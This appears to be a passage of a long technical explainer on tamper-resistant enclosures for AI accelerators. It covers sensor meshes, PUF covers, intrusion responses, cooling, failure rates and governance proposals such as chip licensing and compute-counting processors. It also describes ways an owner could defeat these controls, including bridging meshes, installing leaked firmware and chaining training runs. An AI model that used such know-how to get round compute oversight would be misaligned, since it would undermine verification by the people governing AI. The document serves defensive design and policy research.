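| Extreme temperature or voltage | The module responds, or tests show that its secrets stay safe | The module must detect it and respond |
| Deliberately induced faults | No specific physical requirement | The module must have protection |

An attacker who drills through the side of a level 3 module may therefore set off no alarm. *Tamper Resistance* describes a huge gap between levels 3 and 4 in earlier versions of the standard, with level 3 devices often easy for experts to attack. IBM engineers had proposed six levels, but the standard adopted only the first three and the sixth, which became level 4. Many of the better commercial products therefore fell between levels 3 and 4, at what the industry calls "level 3.5".

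Few products have reached level 4, the highest FIPS 140 rating. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at that level, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. That count may no longer hold, because the US standards agency NIST had scheduled the remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to move to its historical list in September 2026. A buyer now needs to check that a module has a level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-3, and that level 4 applies to its physical security as well as its overall rating.

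### How a mesh detects a hole

The simplest mesh is an alarm wire like those on chips, but long enough to zigzag across the entire inner surface of the enclosure. A circuit measures the wire's resistance, which rises enormously if the wire is cut and falls if neighbouring turns short together.

The difficult case is an attacker who bridges part of the conductor before cutting it. Suppose the track is 10 metres long and the bridge bypasses one centimetre:

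0.01 ÷ 10 = 0.1 per cent less resistance

Copper's resistance changes by about 0.4 per cent per degree Celsius, so a temperature change of a quarter of a degree can alter it as much as a bridge that bypasses 0.1 per cent of the track. Nichrome's resistance varies much less. A designer can also run two tracks side by side and compare them, because a temperature change affects both while a bridge usually affects only one. Replacing one long track with several shorter ones also helps, because the same bridge then bypasses a larger share of the track it touches.

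A capacitive mesh has two layers of conductors that cross each other with an insulator in between. Each crossing is a tiny capacitor, which a circuit can measure by applying a varying voltage to one conductor and picking up the signal on the other. A hole removes part of a crossing or cuts a conductor, which disconnects all the crossings beyond the cut. The circuit measures many crossings separately, which gives much more detail than a single resistance value. An attacker who bridges a cut therefore also has to restore the capacitances nearby.

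The spacing of the conductors sets the smallest hole that is sure to sever one. If they are 100 micrometres wide and 100 micrometres apart, the worst place for a hole to start is just inside the edge of a conductor. To cut all the way through the next one it must span

100 + 100 + 100 = 300 micrometres,

or about a third of a millimetre. A smaller hole might still damage a conductor and change its capacitance, but only if it happens to be in the right place.

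### Radio, light, temperature and radiation

A radio sensor monitors the space inside an enclosure instead of its wall. One antenna sends a known signal at many frequencies and another receives it. The signal arrives by many routes, some direct and some after bouncing off the casing and components. These copies of the signal reinforce each other at some frequencies and partly cancel at others. The pattern across frequencies depends on the position of everything inside, so pushing an object through the wall changes the pattern.

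Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte, in *Enclosure-PUF*, demonstrated this for larger structures such as ordinary computers, and describe it as easy to retrofit. Nobody has to wrap the machine in a fine mesh, which is attractive for a whole server tray. But the wavelength limits what the sensor can see. At 5 gigahertz it is

3 × 10⁸ metres per second ÷ 5 × 10⁹ per second = 6 centimetres,

and objects much smaller than that scatter little of the signal. A long metal needle still conducts well enough to show up. A thin glass or plastic tool should be much harder to detect, and Petrie and Aarne note that the tests they know of used only metal probes. Fans and vibrating cables might cause false alarms, since they also move inside the space.

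Other sensors cover attacks that leave the mesh intact. The inside of a sealed module is dark, so a light detector can reveal an opening, unless the attacker works in the dark or at a wavelength the detector misses. A temperature sensor guards against attempts to freeze the memory. Measuring how fast the temperature changes helps distinguish a cold spray, which chills a module in seconds, from a cold warehouse, which takes hours. Radiation sensors detect X-rays and similar radiation. Voltage sensors detect the disturbances used in fault injection, and they must be fast enough to catch an attack like Chypnosis.

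### A cover that yields a key

All of these alarms need power, so a module with secrets in its memory needs a working battery from the day it leaves a trusted factory. An enclosure PUF doesn't need a battery, because cutting it destroys the key even with the power off. It works like the coating PUF but uses a foil large enough to cover a circuit board.

*B-TREPID* (2018) introduced a foil of this kind that measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres and wraps around the board's casing. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, with the same width and spacing as in the example above. Further copper layers on the outside block electrical interference, and the foil is about 0.3 millimetres thick in total. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) presented a version that covers only the top or bottom of a board.

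Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, describe how such a cover produces a key. The electrodes cross at 16 × 16 = 256 points. The capacitances there depend partly on general properties of the production run, such as the thickness of the copper, which would be similar in many covers. The circuit therefore measures two electrodes of one layer against each electrode of the other and records only the difference:

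8 pairs × 16 electrodes = 128 differences

It then subtracts each group's average to remove variations that affect the whole group. Across 115 covers, the remaining differences had a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farad), while repeated measurements of the same cover varied by only 1.7 femtofarads. Because the variation between covers was almost 18 times the measurement noise, these differences can serve as a cover's recognisable fingerprint.

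Each difference gives three bits. Every time the module starts, it uses helper data to recover its secret from these bits, as with the coating PUF. The secret then unlocks the module's other keys. Because the secret comes from a random number generator, the owner can enrol the same cover again with a new secret, for example after shipping.

The error correction has to correct errors caused by noise and temperature but not those caused by drilling. Garb and colleagues used a wiretap code for this, which is designed so that someone with a poorer reading learns almost nothing. In their simulation, an undamaged module could reliably read 102 positions in the code, and an attacker could still read 22 of them after drilling. The code fills those 22 with random symbols, so the secret depends on the other 80.

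| Property | Prototype result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hole the design should detect | 250 to 300 micrometres | Electrode layout and measured effects of drilling |
| Time to measure a cover | 50 milliseconds | Measurement |
| Failure to recover the key | 1 to 4 in a million starts | Simulation at 20 °C |
| Supported temperature | +5 to +35 °C | Code design based on measured covers |

The temperature range suits a bank module in an air-conditioned room. At 60 °C, the largest change in a single capacitance difference was about 20 femtofarads, or two-thirds of the normal variation between covers. A foil close to a hot accelerator would need to work across a much wider temperature range.

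The security claim has also shrunk. Garb and colleagues calculated that an attacker who drilled a hole would still have to guess about 100 bits. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, pointed out that such a hole destroys only 23 of the 128 measurements:

23 measurements × 3 bits = 69 bits

An attacker can read the rest, and so has at most 2⁶⁹ possibilities to try, about two billion times fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. They also proved that 100 bits of security would require at least 389 measuring cells, unless the helper data leaked information about the secret. For 128 bits, the usual target today, the minimum is 459 cells with three bits each. They found that about 1,400 cells would be enough, even against an attacker who can take finer measurements than the module does.

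The existing prototype does not reach the strength of an ordinary 128-bit cipher. Adding cells could strengthen it, but would require finer electrodes or a larger foil. Maringer and Hiller consider shrinking the electrodes feasible.

### Why the enclosure PUF still needs an alarm

A running module has already derived its key, so an attacker who breaks in then doesn't need an intact cover. The module itself has to detect the damage and erase the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving a PUF key could take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within about a millisecond. The prototype's time of 50 milliseconds includes only the measurement, not the error correction. A drill moving at 10 millimetres a second would advance half a millimetre in that time, which is more than the thickness of the foil. The prototypes therefore have faster circuits that check the mesh while the module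 runs, and these do need power.

A probe or laser could also read the derived key in the module's wires and registers, as with any PUF. Petrie and Aarne consider a PUF with enough randomness to generate many different keys, so that it rarely has to produce the same one twice. But data stored on the device stays encrypted under one key, which the module has to derive again every time it needs the data.

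Garb and colleagues acknowledge that lasers can make holes only a few tens of micrometres wide, which error correction alone won't catch. They rely on a thick casing and potting to keep probes away from the board, because deeper holes tend to be wider and the fine tip of a commercial probing needle is only a few millimetres long. The power supply remains outside the cover, so the module has to monitor it for voltage faults.

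### From erasing keys to destroying the chip

What a module should do after an alarm depends on what its designer wants to deny the attacker. Petrie and Aarne discuss several responses for accelerators:

| Response | What it denies the attacker | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing keys | Secrets, and the ability to sign as this chip | Power for the alarm, or a PUF | Standard in bank modules |
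| Missing "all OK" signal | Continued trust from others | Regular contact and someone to investigate | Builds on existing attestation |
| Overvoltage | Further use of the chip | Stored electrical energy | Proposed; could suit a retrofit |
| Antifuses | Further use of the chip | A redesigned die | Known components, new purpose |
| Reactive material | Further use of the chip | A charge on or near the die | Experimental for accelerators |

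Erasing keys is fast and harms nothing else in the module. If the accelerator also holds model weights, it must erase those too, or the memory holding them must lose power. Other machines must then be able to detect the intrusion, or the owner might repair the enclosure and put the compromised accelerator back into use.

With an "all OK" signal, each accelerator regularly confirms that its enclosure is intact, and someone investigates when a message fails to arrive. An attacker therefore can't silence the alarm by cutting its wire, as they could with a siren. Each message needs a signature and a fresh random number from the recipient, or an attacker could replay an old message.

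If the module sends a signal every hour, an attacker has up to an hour before the next one is due, which is far too long if the aim is to protect a key. Power cuts and network faults also stop the signal, so investigators would spend much of their time on accidental outages. An owner who has openly abandoned an agreement can also ignore the investigators.

Permanent disablement is meant for that owner. In the overvoltage design, capacitors charge during normal operation and discharge into critical parts of the chip when an alarm goes off. This requires no change to the main die, but the capacitors and their connections would have to be inside the protected space, or an attacker could disconnect them before touching the sensor. Designers would also have to show by testing that the discharge reliably ruins the chip, since a partly damaged accelerator may still be useful.

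A chip could respond to an intrusion by disabling itself with antifuses, which start out disconnected and connect permanently when they receive a high voltage. The designer would spread thousands or millions of them across the chip and make its circuits work only when a particular pattern of them is connected. After an alarm, the chip would connect many more so that the circuits stop working, and the attacker would have to repair the antifuses one by one with an ion beam. This damage is harder to undo than damage from a burst of voltage at a few points, but only the chip's maker can add antifuses, and only to new designs.

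Reactive material would destroy the chip with heat. Military devices have used this method before. One American wartime cipher machine had thermite charges, and some later devices seal each memory chip in a steel can with a charge just large enough to destroy the chip without releasing gas. Petrie and Aarne mention nanothermite on the chip's surface as a more experimental option. Air freight, fire safety and the presence of maintenance staff would complicate the use of reactive material in a data centre.

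### Why erasing a key may leave a working accelerator

Erasing a bank module's keys makes it worthless to a thief who wanted those keys. An AI accelerator still has all its arithmetic circuits after its keys are erased, so if the aim is to stop its owner from breaking a rule, the erased key has to protect something the chip can't run without.

The obvious candidate is firmware. The maker could encrypt each accelerator's copy of the firmware F with a key K that is unique to that accelerator:

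stored copy on chip 1 = encryption of F with K₁
stored copy on chip 2 = encryption of F with K₂

Opening chip 1 destroys the key K₁, which makes the chip's stored copy of the firmware F unreadable. But F is the same on every chip, so an owner who gets one unencrypted copy can load it onto chip 1, chip 2 and every other accelerator of that model. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy. Secure boot might not block it, since the leaked firmware could carry the manufacturer's genuine signature.

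The maker could instead encrypt something unique to each chip, such as the tuning values that correct for small differences in its manufacture, so that one leak would not unlock the whole fleet. But an owner with the tuning procedure might still be able to measure new values, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that such secrets would stop a sophisticated adversary.

An enclosure PUF needs no battery to destroy a key, but on its own it can't damage a chip that has no power. An owner could switch off an accelerator, cut away the enclosure and then install leaked firmware. To prevent this by damaging the chip with overvoltage or antifuses, the module would need a battery to keep a sensor active and power the response.

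An accelerator that loses its key when opened can no longer sign valid attestations, so an honest cluster can reject it and an inspector can identify it. That may deter an owner who wants to cheat secretly, but an owner with thousands of modified accelerators could connect them to each other instead.

### False alarms and flat batteries

A stricter alarm threshold catches smaller intrusions but also causes more false alarms from vibration, power disturbances, electromagnetic interference and, above all, temperature. The HP Atalla Ax160, a commercial bank module, treats any temperature below −20 °C or above 100 °C as tampering. Some military equipment has to work between −55 and +155 °C, which leaves far fewer temperatures that an alarm can treat as tampering.

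Small error rates add up in a large fleet. In the scheme that Garb and colleagues describe, a module that can't recover its key treats this as an attack and erases its secrets. If 100,000 modules each restart once a week and one start in a million fails, the owner loses the keys of

100,000 × 52 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 5 modules a year.

That would be a nuisance with key erasure, since a trusted person could enrol the modules again. At the stricter target that Maringer and Hiller mention, one failure in a billion, it would happen about once in 200 years. But these figures assume that failures are independent, and a broken air-conditioning system could push a whole room of modules out of their temperature range at once.

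Active sensors face the same arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne suggest a distributed network in which each sensor can trigger the response, so that an attacker can't defeat the system at a single point. Suppose each accelerator has ten sensors, and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 years. In a fleet of 100,000, that makes

100,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 false alarms a year.

If the modules respond by permanently disabling their accelerators, the owner loses 1,000 working ones. Requiring two sensors to trigger would prevent most of these losses, but an attacker could then disable all but one sensor and break in. A staged response seems more practical. The module could pause the accelerator and erase its keys when any sensor triggers, and destroy the accelerator only on strong evidence of intrusion, such as a severed mesh.

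If its battery runs low, a well-designed module erases its keys while it still has the energy to do so, and the owner loses them without any attack. Batteries also add weight, and their voltage falls in the cold, which makes shipping harder. A technician can replace a battery kept outside the sealed core, but an attacker can reach it too, so the module needs a reserve of power inside to finish its response. A module that is nearly always in use would draw on its battery only during transport, repairs and power cuts, so battery capacity may matter less in a data centre than in storage at a warehouse.

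### Secret designs and published breaks

Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the tamper protection in the IBM and Private Machines level 4 devices. Makers withhold it because a description of the sensors would save an attacker some work. Buyers therefore have to rely on a certificate and on the fact that no one has published a successful attack. That may not be enough for an international agreement, because each side would want to check that the other has not planted a weakness.

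Published evidence only modestly supports keeping a module's design secret. The IBM 4758 was extensively documented, yet researchers published no break of its enclosure. Open publication of the enclosure PUF let Maringer and Hiller find an overstated security claim before anyone relied on it in a product. A maker could publish the layout and measuring method and keep only each module's measurements secret, much as cryptographers publish a cipher and protect the key.

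In its summary of a talk on commercial bank-type modules, the German hackers' association CCC (2019) lists carbon meshes, light detectors and temperature sensors among the modules' defences. It adds that researchers had recently questioned the security of these products and that makers had discontinued some of them.

Other modules failed without anyone touching the enclosure. *Tamper Resistance* reports that researchers found code in the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3 that let them authorise the export of live keys. In 2019, two researchers used a software flaw in a Gemalto SafeNet module to install their own firmware, which could download all the module's secrets. Even the 4758 ran a banking application that leaked PINs or keys when a programmer sent it a certain series of commands. Many of these flaws came from supporting older equipment, and payment companies kept requiring new functions that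 introduced more flaws.

An accelerator's software is larger than a bank module's and changes more often. Even a perfect enclosure would not protect against a software flaw, because an attacker could exploit the flaw without opening the enclosure and triggering its sensors.

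## Can an AI accelerator be sealed and still be cooled and repaired?

A bank's security module gives off little heat, and the bank can replace the whole unit when it fails. An AI accelerator gives off more than a kilowatt of heat and usually shares its work with thousands of others, some of which are always failing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the research on hardware security has dealt with low-power smartcards and microcontrollers, so adapting secure enclosures to AI accelerators may take substantial work.

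The designer's main decision is how much equipment to enclose, because a smaller enclosure is easier to keep shut but harder to cool.

### Where to put the boundary

The smallest practical boundary surrounds one chip package. An attacker would probably need a focused ion beam to change anything inside it, and the maker can add the protection in the factory, before anyone can divert the chip. HBM is already inside, but all the other traffic has to leave in encrypted form. On an H100, that means 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. At the 75 operations per byte that Petrie and Aarne assume, encrypting both would take

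(900 + 128) × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.9 per cent

of the chip's arithmetic, or less with dedicated circuits. Makers are already moving this way. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, encrypts every bus, including the whole NVLink network.

A larger sealed enclosure usually leaves less traffic to encrypt, but the layout of the machine matters more than the size. Sealing a board of eight H100s encloses its NVLink traffic but leaves the host processor and its memory outside, where an attacker can tap the memory bus. In the Blackwell version of the NVL72, a server tray contains four accelerators and their host processors and memory. Sealing the tray would protect the memory bus from taps, but the NVLink cables run to switches elsewhere in the rack, so their traffic would need encryption. Sealing the whole rack encloses both the memory buses and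 the NVLink cables. Only the network cables then leave the enclosure, and modern network cards already have encryption circuits.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | What an attacker faces | What to encrypt on leaving | Retrofit | Loss if one accelerator fails and nobody may open the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 1 | A tiny surface that requires laboratory tools | Everything except HBM traffic | Hardest; needs the maker | 1 |
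| Board | 8 (H100) | Openings for power, data and cooling | Traffic to the host and network | Needs a design for each board | Up to 8 |
| Tray | 4 (Blackwell NVL72) | The same, plus NVLink connectors | NVLink and network traffic | Easier if it fits a standard tray | Up to 4 |
| Rack | 72 | A large surface with many openings | Network traffic | Easier still | Up to 72 |
| Data centre | Thousands | Walls, guards and staff | Links to the outside | Depends on the building | 1, because technicians work inside |

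Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, since they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. But a larger surface has more room for flaws, and an attacker who gets through it once can reach every accelerator inside.

Several racks can also share an enclosure. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks. MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimates that the materials for the enclosure and the related filters, sensors and jammers would cost $35,000 to $150,000. At $4 million a rack, that is 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the equipment inside. The metal is cheap because it only has to limit hidden communication to a few kilobits a second. Guards and inspectors have to deal with anyone who tries to drill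 through it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running AI models, with strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information out of a cluster, so that an auditor could later check what had passed. Neither proposal would do much to stop a technician inside the building from opening a chip.

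The strictest plans therefore combine several boundaries. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for facilities meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It calls for shielded racks for the most sensitive models, tamper protection for the accelerators, and a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling. It leaves undecided whether a rack, a room or a building should separate those models from other systems. It also treats building such facilities as work to plan years ahead, so a whole-building boundary is quick to deploy only if the building already exists.

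### Heat through a layer on the chip

A protective layer directly on the silicon has to carry all the chip's heat to the cooler. Its thermal resistance R, the temperature difference it causes per watt, is

R = t ÷ (k × A)

where t is the thickness of the layer, A is its area and k is the conductivity of the material. The B200's 1,200 watts come to about 600 for each of its two compute dies, ignoring the share of the memory stacks. For a polymer film 50 micrometres thick on a die of 800 square millimetres,

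R = 50 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 800 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.21 kelvin per watt,

and 600 watts raise the temperature by 125 K (a difference of one kelvin equals one degree Celsius). The table compares the film with the layers that a protection die would add. The conductivities are round, typical values for such materials, and the thicknesses are assumptions, not measurements of a product.

| Added layer | Thickness (micrometres) | Conductivity (W/mK) | Added temperature at 600 W |
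|---|---|---|---|
| Polymer film | 50 | 0.3 | 125 K |
| Silicon of the protection die | 100 | 120 | 0.6 K |
| Wiring layers of the protection die | 5 | 1 | 3.8 K |
| Bond made of silicon dioxide | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 K |
| Bond made of polymer adhesive | 5 | 0.3 | 12.5 K |

If the coolant arrives at 40 °C and the transistors have to stay below 90 °C, everything between them can add 50 K in total. The film alone would add two and a half times that. To add only 5 K, it would have to be 2 micrometres thick. The sensor foils used in enclosure PUFs are about 300 micrometres thick, which is too thick to use between an accelerator and its cooler, even with their copper layers. A fine alarm wire might still work there if the maker built it into the wiring of a protection die.

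The protection die is feasible, but the bond affects temperature far more than the silicon does. The three layers add about 5 K with a silicon dioxide bond and about 17 K with adhesive.

These figures are averages over the whole die, and some circuits produce much more heat than others. A block that produces three times the average heat per square millimetre could raise the figures to about 15 K and 51 K. The silicon would spread some of the heat sideways and reduce the peak, but a protection die bonded with adhesive could still use up the entire allowance.

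Power is also rising. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists 120 to 140 kilowatts for racks with 72 Blackwell accelerators, including the newer GB300 version. The higher figure works out to about 1,940 watts per accelerator, although this includes a share of the power used by host processors, switches and other parts. If the accelerator produced all of that heat, the polymer film would add about 200 K to its temperature, and the protection die with a silicon dioxide bond would add about 8 K.

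### Carrying heat out of a larger enclosure

An enclosure that contains the cooler as well as the chip can have thick walls and an ordinary mesh, but the heat still has to get out. The flow of air or liquid this takes is

flow = power ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

with the heat capacity measured per cubic metre. An air-cooled server with eight H100s uses 10 kilowatts or more. If the air warms by 15 K on its way through, the server needs

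10,000 ÷ (1,200 × 15) ≈ 0.56 cubic metres of air a second.

At 5 metres a second, this air would need an opening of about 0.11 square metres, or 33 centimetres square. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat per cubic metre, so a pipe with an inside diameter of 1.4 centimetres would be wide enough even at 1 metre a second. A 130-kilowatt rack cooled by air moving at 5 metres a second would need an opening of more than 1.4 square metres, larger than the front of a typical rack. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* lists liquid cooling as mandatory for these racks.

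An air opening must not give an attacker a straight path to the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling it with metal-coated foam that blocks the line of sight, and using a radio sensor to detect changes in the foam's shape. But foam slows the air, so the fans have to work harder. In MIRI's design, ducts for air, coolant and cables make at least two right-angle turns, though a flexible tool might still get round them. Each turn also weakens ultrasound, which hidden hardware could use to send data. MIRI warns that the openings for strong airflow, thick power cables and many optical links make it hard to meet the strictest radio-shielding standards.

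Liquid cooling needs a far smaller opening in the wall than air cooling, and a grille inside the pipes can block solid tools. But the liquid can carry signals. MIRI estimates that hidden hardware could send hundreds of kilobits a second as voltage changes through even high-purity water, and sound travels well along the pipes. MIRI proposes letting the water fall through air into a transparent tank inside the enclosure. The air gap interrupts sound and would expose a cable hidden in the pipe. Grounding the water in the tank counters the voltage signals.

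The owner also controls the coolant's temperature and could use the coolant to chill the memory, so the module's temperature alarm has to monitor the coolant too.

The third arrangement that Petrie and Aarne describe is a closed loop, in which the liquid around the chips never leaves the enclosure. Its heat passes through a metal wall to a second liquid outside. The enclosure then needs no openings for pipes, although power and data still have to get in and out.

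The heat exchanger also gives the designer a much larger area to work with. Spread over half a square metre, the 1,200 watts of one B200 would raise the temperature across the same 50-micrometre film by

1,200 × 50 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.4 K.

Even a polymer layer as thick as a sensor foil would add only 2.4 K, so the mesh could cover the heat exchanger too, if it tolerated the warm coolant. The loop also needs a pump inside the enclosure. A worn pump or a slow leak could stop working accelerators, and nobody could repair either one without breaking the seal.

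### How often something inside will fail

If each accelerator has a probability p of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure among n of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

assuming that the failures are independent. A recent large training run gives a rough ceiling for p. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report on Llama 3, a language model trained on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If every interruption had meant one dead accelerator, the yearly rate would have been

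(466 ÷ 16,000) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 20 per cent.

The true rate must have been lower. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems, but those included faults in other parts, and not every interruption requires a replacement. The table therefore shows 20 per cent as an upper limit beside two illustrative lower rates.

| Accelerators sealed together | At 1% a year | At 5% a year | At 20% a year |
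|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 8 | 8% | 34% | 83% |
| 72 | 52% | 97.5% | Over 99.9% |

If sealed units had to be discarded after their first failure, an owner would lose about a third of eight-accelerator units each year at the 5 per cent rate, and nearly all racks of 72. Cables, power supplies and network cards also fail, which is a good reason to keep replaceable parts outside the seal wherever the traffic through them is encrypted.

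### Spare capacity

A sealed unit can keep working after some of its accelerators fail, much as a solid-state drive works around worn-out memory. Petrie and Aarne note that this is easier in an NVL72, where central switches connect the accelerators, than in Google's grid of TPU accelerators, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

At a 5 per cent annual failure rate, a rack of 72 accelerators loses 3.6 a year on average. If its work requires only 64, it has a 99 per cent chance of lasting the year without repair. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator has a working life of about three years. For a 95 per cent chance of lasting that long without repair, the rack would need 15 spares, so its owner could count on only 57 of the 72. Petrie and Aarne say that extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1 to 2 per cent in typical scenarios, 5 per cent where regulation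 requires the protection and 20 per cent with high-level backing. Keeping 15 of 72 accelerators in reserve would be hard to justify by those thresholds.

The owner can use the spares instead of leaving them idle. If all 72 accelerators run until they fail, the rack loses about 7 per cent of its capacity on average over the three years. This arrangement suits a service that can divide its work among the remaining accelerators, but not a training program written for a fixed number.

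### Opening a sealed unit with permission

Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once closed, but they also want maintenance rules that stop anyone from using a repair as cover for tampering. For a large fleet, planned openings look unavoidable. If an operator had 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72 and 5 per cent failed each year, repairing each one immediately would mean 5,000 openings a year, or about 14 a day. If every rack could tolerate a few failures and wait for an annual service, there would be about 1,400 openings a year, or four a day, and inspectors could attend them on a schedule.

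In one workable procedure, the owner and the inspecting body would both sign the permission to unlock the module. The module would erase its keys and any model weights before unlocking. After the repair, an inspector would compare the interior with reference images and close the enclosure. The module would then measure its cover again and receive a new key, and other machines would reject the old one. Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires similar precautions for work in the most sensitive areas, where two authorised people must be present at all times and visiting vendors must be continuously escorted.

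If the module destroys its accelerators when someone breaks in, the permission to open it also has to switch off that response. Anyone who stole a permission could then open the module without destroying the accelerators, so each one should work for a single module, expire quickly and take effect only after the module's keys have been erased.

Sealing a tray or rack is therefore most practical when authorised people can reopen it and only the package is permanently protected. If something inside the permanent seal fails, the owner loses one accelerator, which they would normally replace as a whole anyway.

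### Warranties

A seal complicates any warranty that requires the maker to examine a failed part. If another company adds a layer between the chip and its cooler, the maker could blame that layer for overheating and refuse the claim. A retrofit would therefore need the maker's approval or a supplier willing to insure the accelerators. The dispute doesn't arise if the maker builds in the protection die.

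Returned parts are also a security risk, because the maker's failure-analysis laboratory has the equipment to read them. The module therefore has to erase its secrets before it is sent back. If the fault has cut off its power, this can be impossible, and the owner may have to destroy the part and give up the warranty claim. A purchase contract would need to cover this case and specify who pays when a false alarm disables a working accelerator.

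## What has been proposed for AI hardware, and by whom?

The best-known proposals for AI chips would let a government or chip maker check or limit what a chip's owner does with it. While banks seal their security modules to keep thieves out, the protection on these chips would have to withstand the owner, who keeps the chip on their own premises and arranges its repairs.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. Petrie and Aarne's design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would use a separate processor inside a secure enclosure to check what the accelerator does. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small locks across the die.

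| Proposal | Purpose | Physical protection | Stage | A caveat from its authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security module (CNAS) | Enforce export rules, later international ones | Tamper evidence first, stronger protection later | Outline design | Current security features aren't ready for determined attackers |
| Flexible guarantees (Petrie and Aarne) | Prove past use or bind future use | A tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure | Detailed design and an early prototype | States can probably get into today's best enclosures |
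| Embedded off-switches (Petrie) | Stop unlicensed chips from working | The die itself, with an enclosure as an extra | Design on paper | New chips take years to design and to displace old ones |

### An operating licence for each chip

CNAS considers export control the most promising early use for its module. US rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers divert some chips after a legal sale elsewhere. The module would let a chip run only with valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence for that chip. If the chip were found in a country where it wasn't allowed, the maker or a regulator could decline to renew its licence.

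Much of the technology already exists. For example, iPhones block unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But makers don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, so CNAS proposes adding protection in stages. First, new firmware could add a simple licence to chips already due for export. The next step would be to make chips tamper-evident, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would have stronger protection and need fewer inspections.

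CNAS estimates that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years. It suggests giving firms that do this work better access to export markets. University and commercial laboratories could develop the enclosures, since that work doesn't have to happen inside a chip company. CNAS also recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. Such a prize would help fill the gap in published attacks on leading accelerators.

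RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, described two narrower mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). With offline licensing, a chip stops after a certain amount of use unless its owner obtains a new licence. With a fixed set, an accelerator can communicate at high speed only with a preset group of others, so an owner can't combine many small groups into one large training cluster. Petrie and Aarne suggest enforcing such a limit by encrypting the accelerators' data and giving the keys only to accelerators in the group. An owner who extracted those keys could add more chips to the group, so the fixed set also depends on the packaging.

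RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which deals with theft, defines five security levels for AI developers. The draft SL5 standard is named after the highest. The report also recommends confidential computing, but later attacks that tapped the memory bus have shown that confidential computing itself needs physical protection.

### A processor that checks the accelerator

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned Petrie and Aarne's design. It is meant to let an AI developer prove that it kept to a rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run, without revealing its model. The guarantee processor would monitor the accelerator from inside the enclosure and sign a certificate confirming that the developer had complied.

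Counting the operations behind a model is harder than it sounds. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its answer back. The correct total is 3,000. If each accelerator kept only a running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every accelerator that contributed. When it receives a new count for one of them, it keeps whichever is higher:

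total = highest count for A + highest count for B = 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000

The list would take up about 30 bytes per accelerator, or 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million, far less than the gigabytes of data that accelerators usually exchange.

A developer could still cheat by saving the results of one run and feeding them into the next as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying any outside data. If each run had to stop at 10²⁶ operations and outside data had to wait three months, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

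None of this works if data can bypass the guarantee processor, so Petrie and Aarne would put it on the only path into the accelerator, an arrangement they call an interlock. They think the most promising location is the network interface controller, the card that connects an accelerator to the wider cluster. Other companies can supply these cards, and Amazon already uses its own in NVL72 systems.

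The enclosure would then have to cover the card, the accelerator and the connections between them. In an NVL72, NVLink traffic bypasses the card, so the enclosure would have to cover the whole rack unless that traffic had its own checks.

Two rivals would also have to trust the guarantee processor itself. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be public, so that each side can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and accept the answer that two of them agree on.

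They estimate that an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their roadmap starts with a tamper-evident enclosure. Adapting existing methods, such as the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, would take two to ten person-years, and the enclosure could be in data centres within one to three years. Designing a dedicated guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40 person-years.

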